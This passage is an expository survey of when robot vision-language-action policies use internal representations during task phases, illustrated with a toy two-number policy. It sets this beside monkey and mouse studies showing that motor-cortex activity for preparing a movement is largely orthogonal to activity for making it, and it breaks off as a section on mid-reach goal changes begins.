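# Time-resolved interpretability of embodied policies across task phases

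## Robot policies, task phases and what a claim about a representation says

An embodied policy is a trained network that repeatedly turns what a robot or simulated agent senses into its next action until a task ends. Interpretability is the study of which numbers inside such a network carry information about an object, an instruction or the progress of a task, and which of them affect behaviour. Time-resolved interpretability studies when they affect it. For example, a network may carry the location of a cup throughout a task, even though the location guides the arm only until the fingers close.

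Researchers usually report what a robot policy represents without saying when. For example, they train a readout on the network's activations, recover the position of a cup, and report that the policy "represents" the cup. Neuroscience gives one reason to specify the time, since activity in the motor cortex occupies largely different directions while an animal prepares a reach (the preparatory subspace) and while it makes the reach (the execution subspace). Timing also matters for supervising robots, because a monitor that recovers the robot's goal before the arm moves may recover nothing during the movement.

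### LIBERO and the phases of a task

Much of the evidence comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 130 simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Each task has a written instruction, a range of starting scenes and a goal predicate, which is a formula about the scene such as On(bowl, plate). The simulation ends as soon as the formula is true. Human experts steered the arm remotely to record 50 demonstrations per task, which a policy learns to imitate. Most later studies use four groups of ten tasks. LIBERO-Spatial varies the layout, LIBERO-Object varies the object to pick up, LIBERO-Goal varies the goal, and LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10) consists of longer tasks.

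One instruction in LIBERO-Spatial is to pick up the black bowl next to the ramekin, a small baking dish, and place it on the plate. The scene holds a second, identical bowl, so the image alone does not determine which one the robot should take. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at the task, from the starting scene to success, failure or timeout. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows an episode in which π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, completed this task in 97 steps. LIBERO runs at 20 steps per second, so the episode took just under five seconds. The time limit was 220 steps, or eleven seconds.

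Within those five seconds the arm approaches the bowl, grasps it, transports it, releases it and withdraws. Each of these steps is a phase. Neither the simulator nor the policy marks the boundaries between phases, so researchers have to place them. Jin and colleagues looked for bends in the gripper's path by keeping the smallest set of waypoints whose connecting lines stay close to the real path, and found about four per episode in LIBERO-Spatial. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, looked for abrupt shifts in the average motor command. The two methods may place the end of "approach" at different points, so a result about a phase depends on how its boundaries were chosen.

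### From camera image to motor command

Most of the policies in these studies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built on a pretrained vision-language model and turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. The name dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google model. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes its control loop. The model received a prompt and an image from the robot's camera and returned a short row of numbers, which the robot translated into a target position, a rotation and a gripper opening. The arm moved a few inches, the model received the same prompt with a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task.

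OpenVLA, an open model that many interpretability studies examine, works in the same way. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations (*OpenVLA*, 2024). At each step, it receives only the current image and the instruction (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). It outputs seven numbers (three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper), each chosen from 256 possible values.

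Newer policies output action chunks. A chunk is a short run of future actions that a policy produces in one query and carries out before it receives another image. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) took the idea from neuroscience, where chunking means grouping individual actions and executing them as one unit. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kim, Finn and Liang used chunks of eight actions to turn OpenVLA into a faster version, OpenVLA-OFT. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) lists models' default settings, which range from 7 to 50 executed actions per query. At LIBERO's speed, that is between about a third of a second and two and a half seconds without a new image.

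Chunk length limits how finely a researcher can time an experiment. A 97-step episode takes thirteen queries with eight-action chunks but only two with fifty-action chunks. With two queries, a researcher can start altering the camera image only at the beginning of the episode or at step 50. Approach and grasp may both fall inside the first chunk, in which case the researcher cannot separate them by changing the input.

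Success rates on LIBERO are now near the maximum, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), but *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models scoring above 90% nearly collapse when the objects are moved. This weakness in the benchmark bears directly on claims about representations. Ide and colleagues found that part of the cause is that the target stays in the same place across all 50 standard starting scenes in six of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks. They moved targets by 4 to 12 centimetres, to places where another model usually still succeeded. With ten actions per query, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 89.5%, and X-VLA's from 97.8% to 22.1%. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a policy that puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command, but drops the soup on the floor when the basket is five centimetres further left.

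If the target never moves within a task, a probe could predict its position perfectly by decoding only which task is running. The probe's accuracy would not show that the policy "represents where the target is."

### Tools for reading and changing a network

For each input, a network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. The methods below either read these activations or change them.

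A linear probe is the simplest readout. It predicts a quantity ξ from the activations x by a weighted sum, ξ̂ = w·x + k, where researchers fit the weights w and the constant k on recorded examples. If the prediction is accurate on new examples, the quantity is decodable. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted such probes to four VLAs and recovered the position of the gripper with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect prediction. They note that the network may never use what the probe finds, so they also changed the activations.

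The usual first check on a probe is to remove its direction from the activations. If v is the probe's weight vector w scaled to length one, the edit replaces each activation x with x − (x·v)v, which removes the component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If behaviour changes, something along v affected it. Steering instead pushes the activation along the direction, replacing x with x + αw, where α sets the strength. Buurmeijer and colleagues computed the smallest push that brings the probe's output into a chosen range. On a real robot, this raised the share of coffee mugs grasped by the handle from 14% to 74%, with 50 attempts per condition.

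A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is used when nobody knows in advance which quantity to look for. It is a second network that encodes the activations h as a small number of active "features" from a large dictionary, then reconstructs h from them. For OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues encoded 4,096 activations using a dictionary of 32,768 features, about 64 of which are active at a time. To change feature i, they scale its strength z by a factor α and add only the resulting difference to the activations, giving h + (α − 1)·z·d, where d is the direction the feature writes along. Setting α = 0 removes the feature's contribution. They add only the difference because replacing the activations with the reconstruction would mix the feature's effect with damage from the SAE. That replacement alone reduced success from 68.0% to 34.8% at the last layer and to almost nothing at earlier layers, although the reconstruction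 captured more than 90% of the variance.

Grant and colleagues used activation injection, recording a policy's activations during a successful episode A and writing them over the activations at the same layers and time steps of another episode B. If the arm then moves as it did in A, the copied activations contained enough information to determine the movement.

Any of these edits can last for a whole episode or part of one. A timed intervention is an edit that lasts for only a chosen part.

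### Three times behind "the policy represents the target"

In the bowl task, the word "target" is ambiguous because the arm has to reach a bowl first and a plate afterwards. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) reports a similar shift in a planner that receives one fixed image and updates an internal state from the actions it has chosen. The task was to pick up a printer and drop it at a table. Attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence the output, highlighted the printer and the path to it until the pick-up, then the table and the path to it. This evidence is qualitative and involved no intervention, but it shows how "the target" can refer to two objects within one episode.

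Even with the object settled, the sentence runs together three different times.

Decoding time is when a probe can recover the information. Every query includes the instruction about the ramekin, so a probe might well recover which bowl is correct from the first query to the last.

Use time is the period when changing the information would change what the robot does. For the choice of bowl, this period could end with the grasp, because from then on the correct bowl is the one in the gripper and the plate is the same either way. Kim and colleagues suggest something similar for a real robot instructed to scoop a named ingredient into a bowl. The words may matter only at specific moments, such as after the robot has grasped the spoon and must move to one ingredient or another. They offered this as an explanation for poor instruction-following and did not test the timing.

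Effect time is when an edit becomes visible. If the edit sends the arm to the wrong bowl, the gripper's path may diverge within a few steps, but LIBERO records a failure only when the time limit runs out at step 220.

Buurmeijer and colleagues define features so that they need not be observable or controllable at every time step. How a robot will grasp an object may not yet be recoverable early in the episode, and once the robot has made the grasp, no later edit can undo the choice. So a probe can fail in the first second and an edit can fail in the fourth even if the representation matters a great deal in between.

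Layers, denoising steps and positions in an action chunk also have an order, which the literature sometimes describes in terms of time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered OpenVLA by overwriting groups of neurons with a fixed value. In an experiment they label "temporal localization", they compared edits to neurons associated with "up" in the early layers, the late layers and all layers. Late edits moved the gripper far more than early ones (0.086 against 0.007 on average, in the simulator's units). All these layers run within a single query, so the result is about depth in the network and does not show when in the task the edit mattered.

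Denoising passes can also be mistaken for steps in the task. Some policies produce a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in several passes. One variant that Kim and colleagues tested takes 50 passes, all of which belong to the same moment of the task because the robot receives no new image while they run.

Positions in a chunk are harder to handle because they correspond to future moments in the task. Jin and colleagues therefore label each activation in the action-producing part of π0.5 by the step at which the policy was queried, the denoising pass, and the offset j of the action it helps produce. An activation computed at step 50 for offset 30 concerns the movement at step 80. Averaging over offsets destroys this information. When Grant and colleagues trained SAEs on activations averaged over all 50 positions of π0.5's chunk and wrote the result back into the network,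 success dropped from 89.9% to 3.3%. They attribute the drop to losing the distinction between approaching an object, interacting with it and finishing the task.

### A claim with a time in it

A timed claim can take the following form. Policy P uses concept c in phase p for outcome Y if intervening on c only during p changes the expected value of Y, with the episode re-run in closed loop. As a difference of two expectations:

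U(c, p) = E[Y | no intervention] − E[Y | c changed during p only]

Both expectations average over the same starting scenes and the same sources of randomness. With Y = 1 for success and 0 for failure, each is a success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of episodes, in 60% when researchers remove the bowl's identity during approach, and in 94% when they remove it during transport. Then U is 0.35 for approach and 0.01 for transport, so the policy uses the bowl's identity during approach and hardly at all during transport. A negative U means that the policy did better without the information.

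Kim and Park provide most of the method needed when c is an input, such as the wrist camera or the instruction. They replace chosen inputs in chosen phases, run the policy to the end, and define the value of the run as its expected final success. They then average the differences between these values over many combinations of intact and replaced inputs, a procedure known as Shapley attribution.

A robot policy acts in a closed loop. Changing one action changes where the arm is, which changes the next image and so the next action. After an intervention, Kim and Park give the policy new images from the altered scene instead of replaying stored ones, because a replay would miss both the errors that grow and those the policy corrects.

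The other is the clock used to define the phases. Kim and Park take phase boundaries from one successful reference episode, shift each to the nearest query, and keep them fixed in every altered run. This gives "during p" a definite meaning, but an arm delayed by the intervention may still be approaching the bowl at a step labeled as transport in the reference episode.

The value of U is also specific to a policy and its test conditions. Ide and colleagues express success as an expectation given both the model and the conditions, and the conditions can matter as much as an edit. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5's success rate rose from 85.7% to 98.2% when it executed ten actions per query instead of fifty.

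Any edit to the activations may disrupt the network, so a large U does not prove that the concept mattered. Jin and colleagues measured this disruption for edits that lasted the whole episode. In the action-producing part of π0.5, weakening a selected feature cut success from 99.0% to 77.0%, while an edit of the same size along a random direction cut it to 89.0%. A claim about a particular phase needs the same random-direction control within that phase. A U of zero is also ambiguous, since the network may hold a second copy of the information, or the policy may recover later in the episode. If the policy recovers, a finer outcome, such as the path of the gripper, will show an effect that final success does not.

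### A toy policy with two numbers

A policy simple enough to work out on paper shows why a claim about a representation has to specify the task phase. The policy's internal state is a pair of numbers (a, b), and it moves a hand along a line with velocity b. The goal g is +1 or −1, equally often, and the hand starts at 0 and should end at 5g.

An episode has ten steps. During the first five steps, called the preparation, a equals the goal g and b is 0, so the state is (g, 0) and the hand doesn't move. At the go signal, the policy copies a into b and sets a to 0. During the last five steps, called the movement, the state is (0, g) and the hand advances by g at every step until it reaches 5g. The values of a and b change only at the go signal or when an experimenter changes them.

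A probe on a decodes the goal perfectly during preparation, because a equals the goal. During the movement a is 0 whatever the goal was, so the same probe performs at chance. A probe on b shows the opposite pattern. If a is erased (set to 0) during preparation, there is no goal to copy into b, so b stays at 0 and the hand never moves. Erasing a after the go signal changes nothing, because a is already 0.

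| | Preparation only | Movement only | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe on a | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a probe on b | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy of one probe on a and b together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success after erasing a | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Success after erasing b | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the notation above, U(a, preparation) = 1 and U(a, movement) = 0. The choice of outcome matters because erasing a at step 3 doesn't change the velocity at step 3, which is 0 with or without the edit. A researcher who measured only the immediate action would conclude that the policy ignores a. The effect appears at step 6, when the hand fails to start moving.

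One erasure at step 3 is enough because the toy policy relies on its memory of the goal. If the goal stayed visible and the policy wrote it into a at every step, the next step would restore it, and only an erasure that lasted until the go signal would do harm. OpenVLA is closer to this second case because it receives a single image and no history.

Erasing a for the whole episode gives 0% success, as does erasing it only during preparation. Erasing b for the whole episode also gives 0%, although the policy uses a and b at different times. An experimenter who saw only the right-hand column of the table would know that both numbers are necessary but not which one the policy uses first.

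The probe trained on both phases together hides the switch most thoroughly. Half of its training examples have the form (g, 0) and half have the form (0, g). Weights of 1 and 1 fit all of them, so the probe predicts the goal as a + b. This sum equals g at all ten steps, so a plot of the probe's accuracy is a flat line at 100%. A researcher would naturally report that the policy represents its goal throughout, which is true but leaves out that the goal has moved from a number that has no effect on the hand to one that drives it.

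Removing the pooled probe's direction does not fix the analysis. The direction is (1, 1), scaled to length one, and removing it from the preparatory state (g, 0) leaves (g/2, −g/2). A new probe would still recover the goal perfectly, since a − b equals g. But b is now −g/2, so the hand moves away from the goal at half speed during preparation and reaches −2.5g by the go signal. If the edit stops at that point, the policy copies g/2 into b, and five steps later the hand is back at 0, where it began.

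## How motor cortex separates preparing a movement from making it

Neurons in the motor cortex change their firing well before an arm moves, in ways that depend on where the arm is about to go. Although the motor cortex sends signals to the spinal cord, which drives the muscles, this early activity does not move the arm.

Researchers usually study this separation with the delayed-reach task. A monkey touches a point in the middle of a screen, a target appears, and the monkey has to hold still until a go cue. During the delay, the monkey knows the target but isn't moving, so researchers can record preparation on its own. The toy policy with two numbers goes through the same two stages, preparing and then moving.

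### Activity that cancels at the muscle

A motor cortex neuron that fires most before a rightward reach may fire most during a leftward one. This contradicts what was long the usual explanation, that preparatory activity is a weaker version of movement activity, too weak to activate the muscles. If preparatory activity were only weaker, the neuron would fire most for the same direction before and during the reach.

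Kaufman, Churchland, Ryu and Shenoy proposed a different explanation in *Cortical activity in the null space* (2014). A muscle receives input from many neurons, so changes in their firing can cancel out. Suppose a muscle's drive is the sum of two neurons' firing rates, and the arm stays still as long as that sum is 60 spikes per second. The neurons can then signal the coming reach without moving the arm by changing their rates by equal amounts in opposite directions.

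| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum (drive to the muscle) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Preparing a rightward reach | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Preparing a leftward reach | 20 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Moving right, version A | 45 | 45 | 90 | 0 |
| Moving left, version A | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Moving right, version B | 55 | 35 | 90 | 20 |
| Moving left, version B | 5 | 25 | 30 | −20 |

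The direction (1, −1), along which the neurons change by opposite amounts, is output-null because changes along it leave the muscle's drive unchanged. The direction (1, 1) is output-potent. If neuron 1 had twice the effect of neuron 2, it would have to change half as much for the changes to cancel. Large populations can have many output-null dimensions. If 100 neurons drive ten muscles through weighted sums, at least 90 of the 100 dimensions affect no muscle. Although output-null activity does not drive the muscles directly, the review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes it as essential to the overall computation.

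Kaufman and colleagues recorded from the primary motor cortex (M1) and the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) while monkeys made straight and curved reaches. Activity during the delay stayed outside the dimensions in which neural activity resembles muscle activity. They inferred from this resemblance which dimensions were output-potent, so the evidence is correlational.

Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, argued that the proposal appears to contradict earlier M1 recordings, in which the population vector already pointed towards the coming reach during the delay. The population vector is the sum of the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by how strongly the neuron fires. If this sum drives the arm, some preparatory activity must be output-potent. But the contradiction holds only if the muscles receive that sum. In the two-neuron example, the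 difference between the neurons' firing also points towards the target, yet it has no effect on the muscle.

### Three possible relations between the two epochs

The output-null account explains why the arm stays still during preparation, but not what happens to the preparatory pattern once the arm moves. In version A of the example, the difference between the neurons disappears when the movement starts, and the reaches differ only in the sum. In version B, the difference persists while the sum changes. The muscle receives the same drive in both versions.

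In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) set out to distinguish three possible relationships between the computations for preparing a movement and making it. If the two computations are independent, activity occupies different dimensions in each epoch, and the pattern across reaches in one epoch has no consistent relation to the pattern in the other. This could happen if preparatory activity reflected the target's location and movement activity reflected the muscles or limb feedback. If the computations overlap, they share dimensions, as in version B. If they are orthogonal but linked, the dimensions change completely, but the state during preparation still predicts the state during movement. The toy policy is of this last type because it copies the goal from a into b.

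Two monkeys were trained to reach to eight targets arranged in a circle, 130 mm from the centre. The delay varied from 0 to 1,000 ms, and the analysis used only trials with delays above 450 ms. The recordings covered 127 neurons in monkey B and 98 in monkey A, from M1 and the adjacent part of PMd. The preparatory epoch was the 300 ms starting 150 ms after the target appeared. The movement epoch was the 300 ms starting 50 ms before the hand moved, about when muscle activity begins to change. Each neuron's average across the eight reaches was subtracted at each moment, so the comparison of dimensions concerns only activity that differs between reaches.

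Across all pairs of neurons, how similarly two neurons responded during preparation barely predicted how similarly they responded during movement, with an R² of 0.11 in monkey B and 0.09 in monkey A. Two neurons whose activity rose and fell together while the monkey waited usually did not do so during movement a few hundred milliseconds later.

Separate groups of neurons for preparing and moving could produce the same result. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by scoring how much more strongly each neuron distinguished between reaches in one epoch than in the other. Two groups would give two clusters, but the scores formed a single cluster around zero. The correlations also changed just as much when the researchers kept only the neurons with strong tuning in both epochs. So largely the same neurons take part in both epochs, in different combinations.

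They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, to each epoch separately. The top ten components from preparation captured most of the variance during preparation but very little during movement, and the top ten from movement captured very little during preparation. This result rules out version B as a description of the motor cortex. It also goes further than the output-null account, which requires preparation to avoid only the dimensions that drive the muscles, not every dimension that movement uses.

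### The alignment index and its chance level

Elsayed and colleagues summarised the overlap in one number, the alignment index:

A = Tr(Dᵀ C D) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₁₀)

C is the covariance matrix of activity during preparation, and the columns of D are the top ten principal components from the movement epoch. The numerator is the preparatory variance that these ten directions capture. The σ's are the ten largest singular values of C, and their sum is the most variance that any ten directions could capture. The index is therefore 0 when the movement directions capture no preparatory variance and 1 when they capture the maximum.

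If three neurons have preparatory covariance diag(4, 1, 0) and movement has only one main direction, d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), then the variance of preparatory activity along d is 0.6² × 4 + 0² × 1 + 0.8² × 0 = 1.44. The largest variance along any single direction is 4, along the first neuron, so the index is 1.44/4 = 0.36.

The index weights directions by how much activity they carry. If the movement direction were (0, 1, 0), it would lie entirely within the dimensions preparation uses, but the index would be only 1/4 because preparation varies little along it. In the two-neuron example, the index is 0 for version A and about 0.31 for version B, even though version B keeps the whole preparatory pattern during movement. A low index alone therefore doesn't show that the preparatory information has left the movement dimensions.

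The index also has to be compared with chance. In the three-neuron example, a direction chosen uniformly at random captures on average a third of the total variance of 5, which gives an index of 0.42. An index of 0.36 is therefore slightly below chance, even though it looks like moderate overlap. Chance overlap is much lower in larger populations. Ten uniformly random directions among 127 neurons capture on average 10/127 of the variance, or about 8%, so a value near zero could reflect the number of neurons.

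Neural activity occupies only part of the space that 127 neurons could in principle fill, and random directions within that part overlap more than random directions in the full space. For a stricter baseline, Elsayed and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 samples of random directions according to the covariance of the activity over the whole task. In both monkeys, the measured index was near zero and significantly lower than this baseline (P < 0.001). Preparatory and movement activity thus overlapped less than expected by chance, even though both are stages of the same action. The result also held in earlier electrode-array recordings, in which monkeys made a larger variety of reaches, and in a re-analysis of Kaufman and colleagues' data.

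### How separate activity can still be linked

If the preparatory and movement dimensions are orthogonal, preparation can affect the movement only through something that transfers information between them. To look for this link, Elsayed and colleagues searched for two exactly orthogonal subspaces, choosing them jointly so that each captured as much variance as possible in its own epoch. In monkey B, two preparatory dimensions captured 68% of the preparatory variance, and four movement dimensions captured 66% of the movement variance. In monkey A, the figures were 70% and 73%.

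The preparatory states for the eight reaches spread apart within 150 ms of the target's appearance, while the movement subspace hardly changed. After the go cue, the preparatory states converged and the movement states spread apart. A linear map connected them:

x_move ≈ W x_prep

Here x_prep is the two-dimensional state 450 ms after the target appeared, x_move is the four-dimensional state 100 ms after the movement began, and W is a 4 × 2 matrix of weights. The fit had an R² of 0.95 in monkey B and 0.97 in monkey A, and the fitted weights also predicted reaches that were not used in the fit.

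This is good evidence that the two patterns correspond, but weaker evidence that one produces the other. The targets lay on a circle, so if both patterns followed the sine and cosine of the target's angle, a linear map would connect them even if information about the target reached each one separately. Variation across trials with the same target is a stronger test, because it shows whether a small deviation in the plan reappears in the movement.

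None of the four published models that Elsayed and colleagues simulated showed the separation found in monkeys. In one, neurons encoded the hand's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk during movement, and the endpoint and peak speed during preparation. In another, the preparatory state set the starting phase and amplitude of an oscillator. The other two were recurrent neural networks, one of which had learned to reproduce muscle activity. All four produced realistic single-neuron activity, but their alignment indices were significantly higher than the monkeys'. In the oscillator and the networks, preparation was output-null, meaning that it did not drive the muscles, but its dimensions lay wholly or partly inside the movement dimensions, as in version B. A network can therefore hold the arm still and generate the right muscle commands without this separation, so a trained controller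 may not have it.

Elsayed and colleagues built a simple model to show that preparation and movement can be separate yet linked. The target drives two preparatory variables towards a fixed value. Just before movement, a switch feeds their state into two movement variables, which then rotate by themselves. Each of 127 simulated neurons mixes all four variables at random. The model gave an alignment index of 0.04 and an accurate linear prediction from preparation to movement. The two stages have to overlap briefly. If the overlap is too short, no information passes, and if it is too long, preparation acts as a continuing input instead of a starting point. They built both the separation and the switch in by hand, so the model shows only that this arrangement can work.

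### Why a decoder may fail in another epoch

Researchers often train a decoder during one part of a task and use it to interpret activity in another. Elsayed and colleagues consider this appropriate when the computations in the two parts overlap, but warn against it when the computations are independent, or orthogonal but linked.

In version A of the two-neuron example, a decoder trained to read the difference during preparation fails once the movement begins, as the probe on a did in the toy policy. In version B, the same decoder continues to work. A failure therefore shows only that the information has left the directions the decoder reads. Testing whether it remains in other directions requires a new decoder trained on the movement epoch.

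Researchers often assume that neurons with similar responses do similar work, but in these monkeys, grouping neurons by their responses during the delay would mostly have given the wrong groups for the reach.

A decoder's success in another epoch is also hard to interpret, because a decoder can be accurate even when the alignment index is low. The index measures variance, while decoding requires only a reliable difference. If preparatory dimensions retain 3% of their activity during movement and the noise is low enough, a sensitive decoder could still recover the target from them.

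### Preparation when nobody imposes a delay

The delay in these experiments is artificial. An animal that has to hold still may be suppressing a movement instead of preparing one, and might skip the preparatory stage when free to move at once. An earlier study by Ames and colleagues found that activity bypassed the delay-period state when there was no delay.

*Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* (Lara, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of starting the same reach. In the cue-initiated condition, monkeys waited for a go cue. In the self-initiated condition, they could reach as soon as the target appeared, but earned more juice the longer they waited, up to 1,200 ms. In the "quasi-automatic" condition, the target moved towards the edge of the screen as soon as it appeared, and the monkeys had to intercept it. They reacted to the moving targets in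 about 200 ms on average, more than 40 ms faster than to the go cue after a delay. The reaches and muscle activity were very similar across conditions, so differences in neural activity were unlikely to reflect different movements.

Lara and colleagues recorded 129 neurons in one monkey and 172 in the other. They used only the cue-initiated trials to find the preparatory and movement subspaces, each with twelve dimensions. In the first monkey, the preparatory subspace captured 80% of the variance during the delay and 3% during movement. The movement subspace captured 85% during movement and 3% during the delay. They then measured activity along the same dimensions in the other two conditions.

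Activity appeared in the preparatory subspace every time. In self-initiated trials it grew as the movement approached, whereas activity that suppressed movement should have faded. In quasi-automatic trials it rose and fell quickly, leading activity in the movement subspace by only 33 ms in one monkey and 42 ms in the other. It remained when the analysis included only the faster half of the reactions, so the slower trials do not explain it.

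The preparatory state was also similar across conditions. The pattern across the eight targets 55 ms before the hand moved was compared between quasi-automatic and cue-initiated trials, and the correlation was 0.99 in one monkey and 0.91 in the other. Movement-subspace activity began an average of 21 ms before muscle activity, early enough to help cause it.

These results make it unlikely that the imposed delay creates the preparatory subspace. They don't prove that a reach requires the subspace, because Lara and colleagues recorded activity without changing it. The team also averaged over many trials, because it recorded too few neurons simultaneously to follow the subspace on single trials.

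Preparation can be so short that task events are a poor guide to when it starts and ends. In the delayed task, a window between the target and the go cue contains only preparation. In the quasi-automatic task, the interval of about 200 ms between the target and the reach contains both preparation and the beginning of movement activity, so a researcher who treated it as one phase would mix the two. Lara and colleagues also concluded that the preparatory subspace changes subtly during the delay, because moving the window that defined it earlier or later made the early or late peak in activity more prominent.

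### How general the separation is

The textbook account of motor cortex is still that neural activity during preparation is nearly orthogonal to activity during movement. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) reviews this account and the finding that preparatory activity is output-null, meaning that its effects on muscle output cancel out.

*Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test so far. It reports recordings from 15,406 units (mostly single neurons) across 51 brain regions in 15 mice. The mice watched a moving pattern whose speed fluctuated, and licked a spout when they detected a lasting increase. Licking or running too early ended the trial, so they had to keep still while they gathered evidence.

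Khilkevich and colleagues defined movement dimensions as those that best matched activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive licking, and movement-null dimensions as those orthogonal to them. In every region with preparatory activity that they could analyse this way, activity stayed in the movement-null dimensions before a lick. It moved into the movement dimensions shortly after the lick began, almost simultaneously across the brain. Outside the early visual areas, brief increases in the pattern's speed also pushed activity along the main movement-null dimension, which explains how evidence could build up in so many regions without causing a lick.

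This extends the output-null account far beyond the motor cortex, but the test differs from the one in monkeys. The mice had only one response, licking, so the analysis follows the build-up to a lick and cannot compare activity patterns for different movements. The analysis also defines the movement dimensions by their similarity to brainstem activity, which does not show that activity along them causes licking.

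*The Hippocampus Preorders Movements for Skilled Action Sequences* reports a related change between planning and executing sequences of movements. Activity patterns in the striatum, thalamus and hippocampus differed between the two phases, and a simple increase in strength could not explain the difference. But it could have come from separate groups of neurons active at different times, an explanation that Elsayed and colleagues had ruled out for their monkeys by recording single neurons.

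Other recent results suggest that the separation is a matter of degree. Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, recorded from the premotor cortex of three monkeys that reached for, grasped and manipulated four objects. These movements are more complex than reaching alone, since the hand and wrist have about 24 degrees of freedom and the elbow and shoulder have four. They computed a new three-dimensional subspace at every millisecond from the differences between the average activity for the four objects, instead of comparing two long windows. They compared subspaces by principal angles, where 0° means that two subspaces share a direction and 90° that they are orthogonal.

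After a brief shift when the instruction appeared, the subspace moved gradually through the delay towards the one at movement onset. Zhao and Schieber also took 100 ms of activity from the start of the movement, projected it into the subspaces from other times, and trained a classifier to identify the object. Accuracy began to rise with subspaces from midway through the delay and peaked at about 90% with those from shortly after the movement began. If the delay subspaces had been orthogonal to the movement subspace, their projections would have contained no information about the object and accuracy would have stayed at baseline.

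Part of this gradual approach may come from noise. The activity patterns for the four objects were close together early in the trial, so noise had more influence on the estimated subspace, and a noisy subspace looks unrelated to any other. But noise does not easily explain the overlap late in the delay. That overlap fits Lara and colleagues' observation that the preparatory subspace drifts, and it means that comparing two widely separated windows can make a gradual change look like a switch. The subspace for holding the object, however, began to appear only after the movement started.

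Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025), in *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, found much more overlap between planning and movement activity than Elsayed and colleagues had. Two monkeys moved a cursor to one of eight corners of a virtual cube, either by hand or through a brain–computer interface (BCI), which turned the firing of selected neurons directly into cursor movement. Ferrea and colleagues recorded from M1, PMd and the parietal reach region, an area that helps plan reaches but does not drive the muscles directly. They took the four dimensions that best explained activity during movement and measured how much of the variance in planning activity these captured.

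| Area and type of control | Planning, monkey Y | Movement, monkey Y | Planning, monkey Z | Movement, monkey Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and PMd, by hand | 46% | 86% | 53% | 76% |
| M1 and PMd, BCI | 67% | 92% | 62% | 83% |
| Parietal reach region, by hand | 87% | 91% | 63% | 74% |
| Parietal reach region, BCI | 88% | 96% | 79% | 87% |

All the differences between planning and movement were statistically significant, but they were small in the parietal region, so a decoder could plausibly carry over from planning to movement much better there than in M1 and PMd. Even in M1 and PMd, four movement dimensions captured about half of the planning variance or more, whereas Elsayed and colleagues' ten captured very little. Preprocessing can affect such figures. For example, a rise in firing shared by all reaches counts as overlap unless researchers subtract it, as Elsayed and colleagues did.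 The table also uses movement activity as the baseline, which is a weaker test than using random dimensions.

The monkeys' hands stayed at rest while they controlled the cursor through the BCI, which helps rule out the explanation that the change between planning and movement simply reflects muscle activity or the feeling of a moving arm. The experiment also provides the trial-to-trial evidence that the linear map lacked. When Ferrea and colleagues rotated the cursor's path by 30°, the monkeys learned to aim off-target to compensate. In M1 and PMd, the deviation the researchers decoded late in planning predicted the deviation early in the movement on the same trial. This held for the neurons that controlled the cursor and for those that did not.

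Some areas prevent early movement in another way. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied a part of the monkey's frontal cortex that controls smooth pursuit, the eye movement that follows a moving object. Activity there reorganised only partly between preparation and movement. Preparatory firing also predicted the coming movement, which is evidence against the output-null account in this area. They propose that the area sets a gain, the strength with which the eyes respond to visual motion. If the eye command is the gain multiplied by the motion of the target, the command stays at zero while the target is still, however high the gain. Preparation can then use the same output as movement without moving the eyes.

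The idea of a single preparatory state is harder to apply to sequences of movements. In monkeys that made several reaches in a row, Zimnik and colleagues (2021) found that the premotor cortex prepared only the next one. In people planning to speak, however, *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* reports that several upcoming phonemes, the individual sounds of a word, could be decoded at once from activity in speech-related premotor areas. Phonemes at different positions in the word shared decoding subspaces. In the prefrontal cortex, Xie and colleagues (2022) had instead found an orthogonal subspace for each position in a sequence. The difference could come from the brain area, the species or the months of training that laboratory animals receive on a fixed set of movements.

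## What motor cortex does when the goal changes during a movement

In the delayed-reach task, the target stays where it first appeared, so a monkey can finish preparing its reach before moving. If the target shifts at the last moment, the arm may already be moving toward the old position when the brain must plan a reach to the new one. Ames, Ryu and Shenoy (2019) recorded from M1 and PMd in this situation in *Simultaneous motor preparation and execution in a last-moment reach correction task*.

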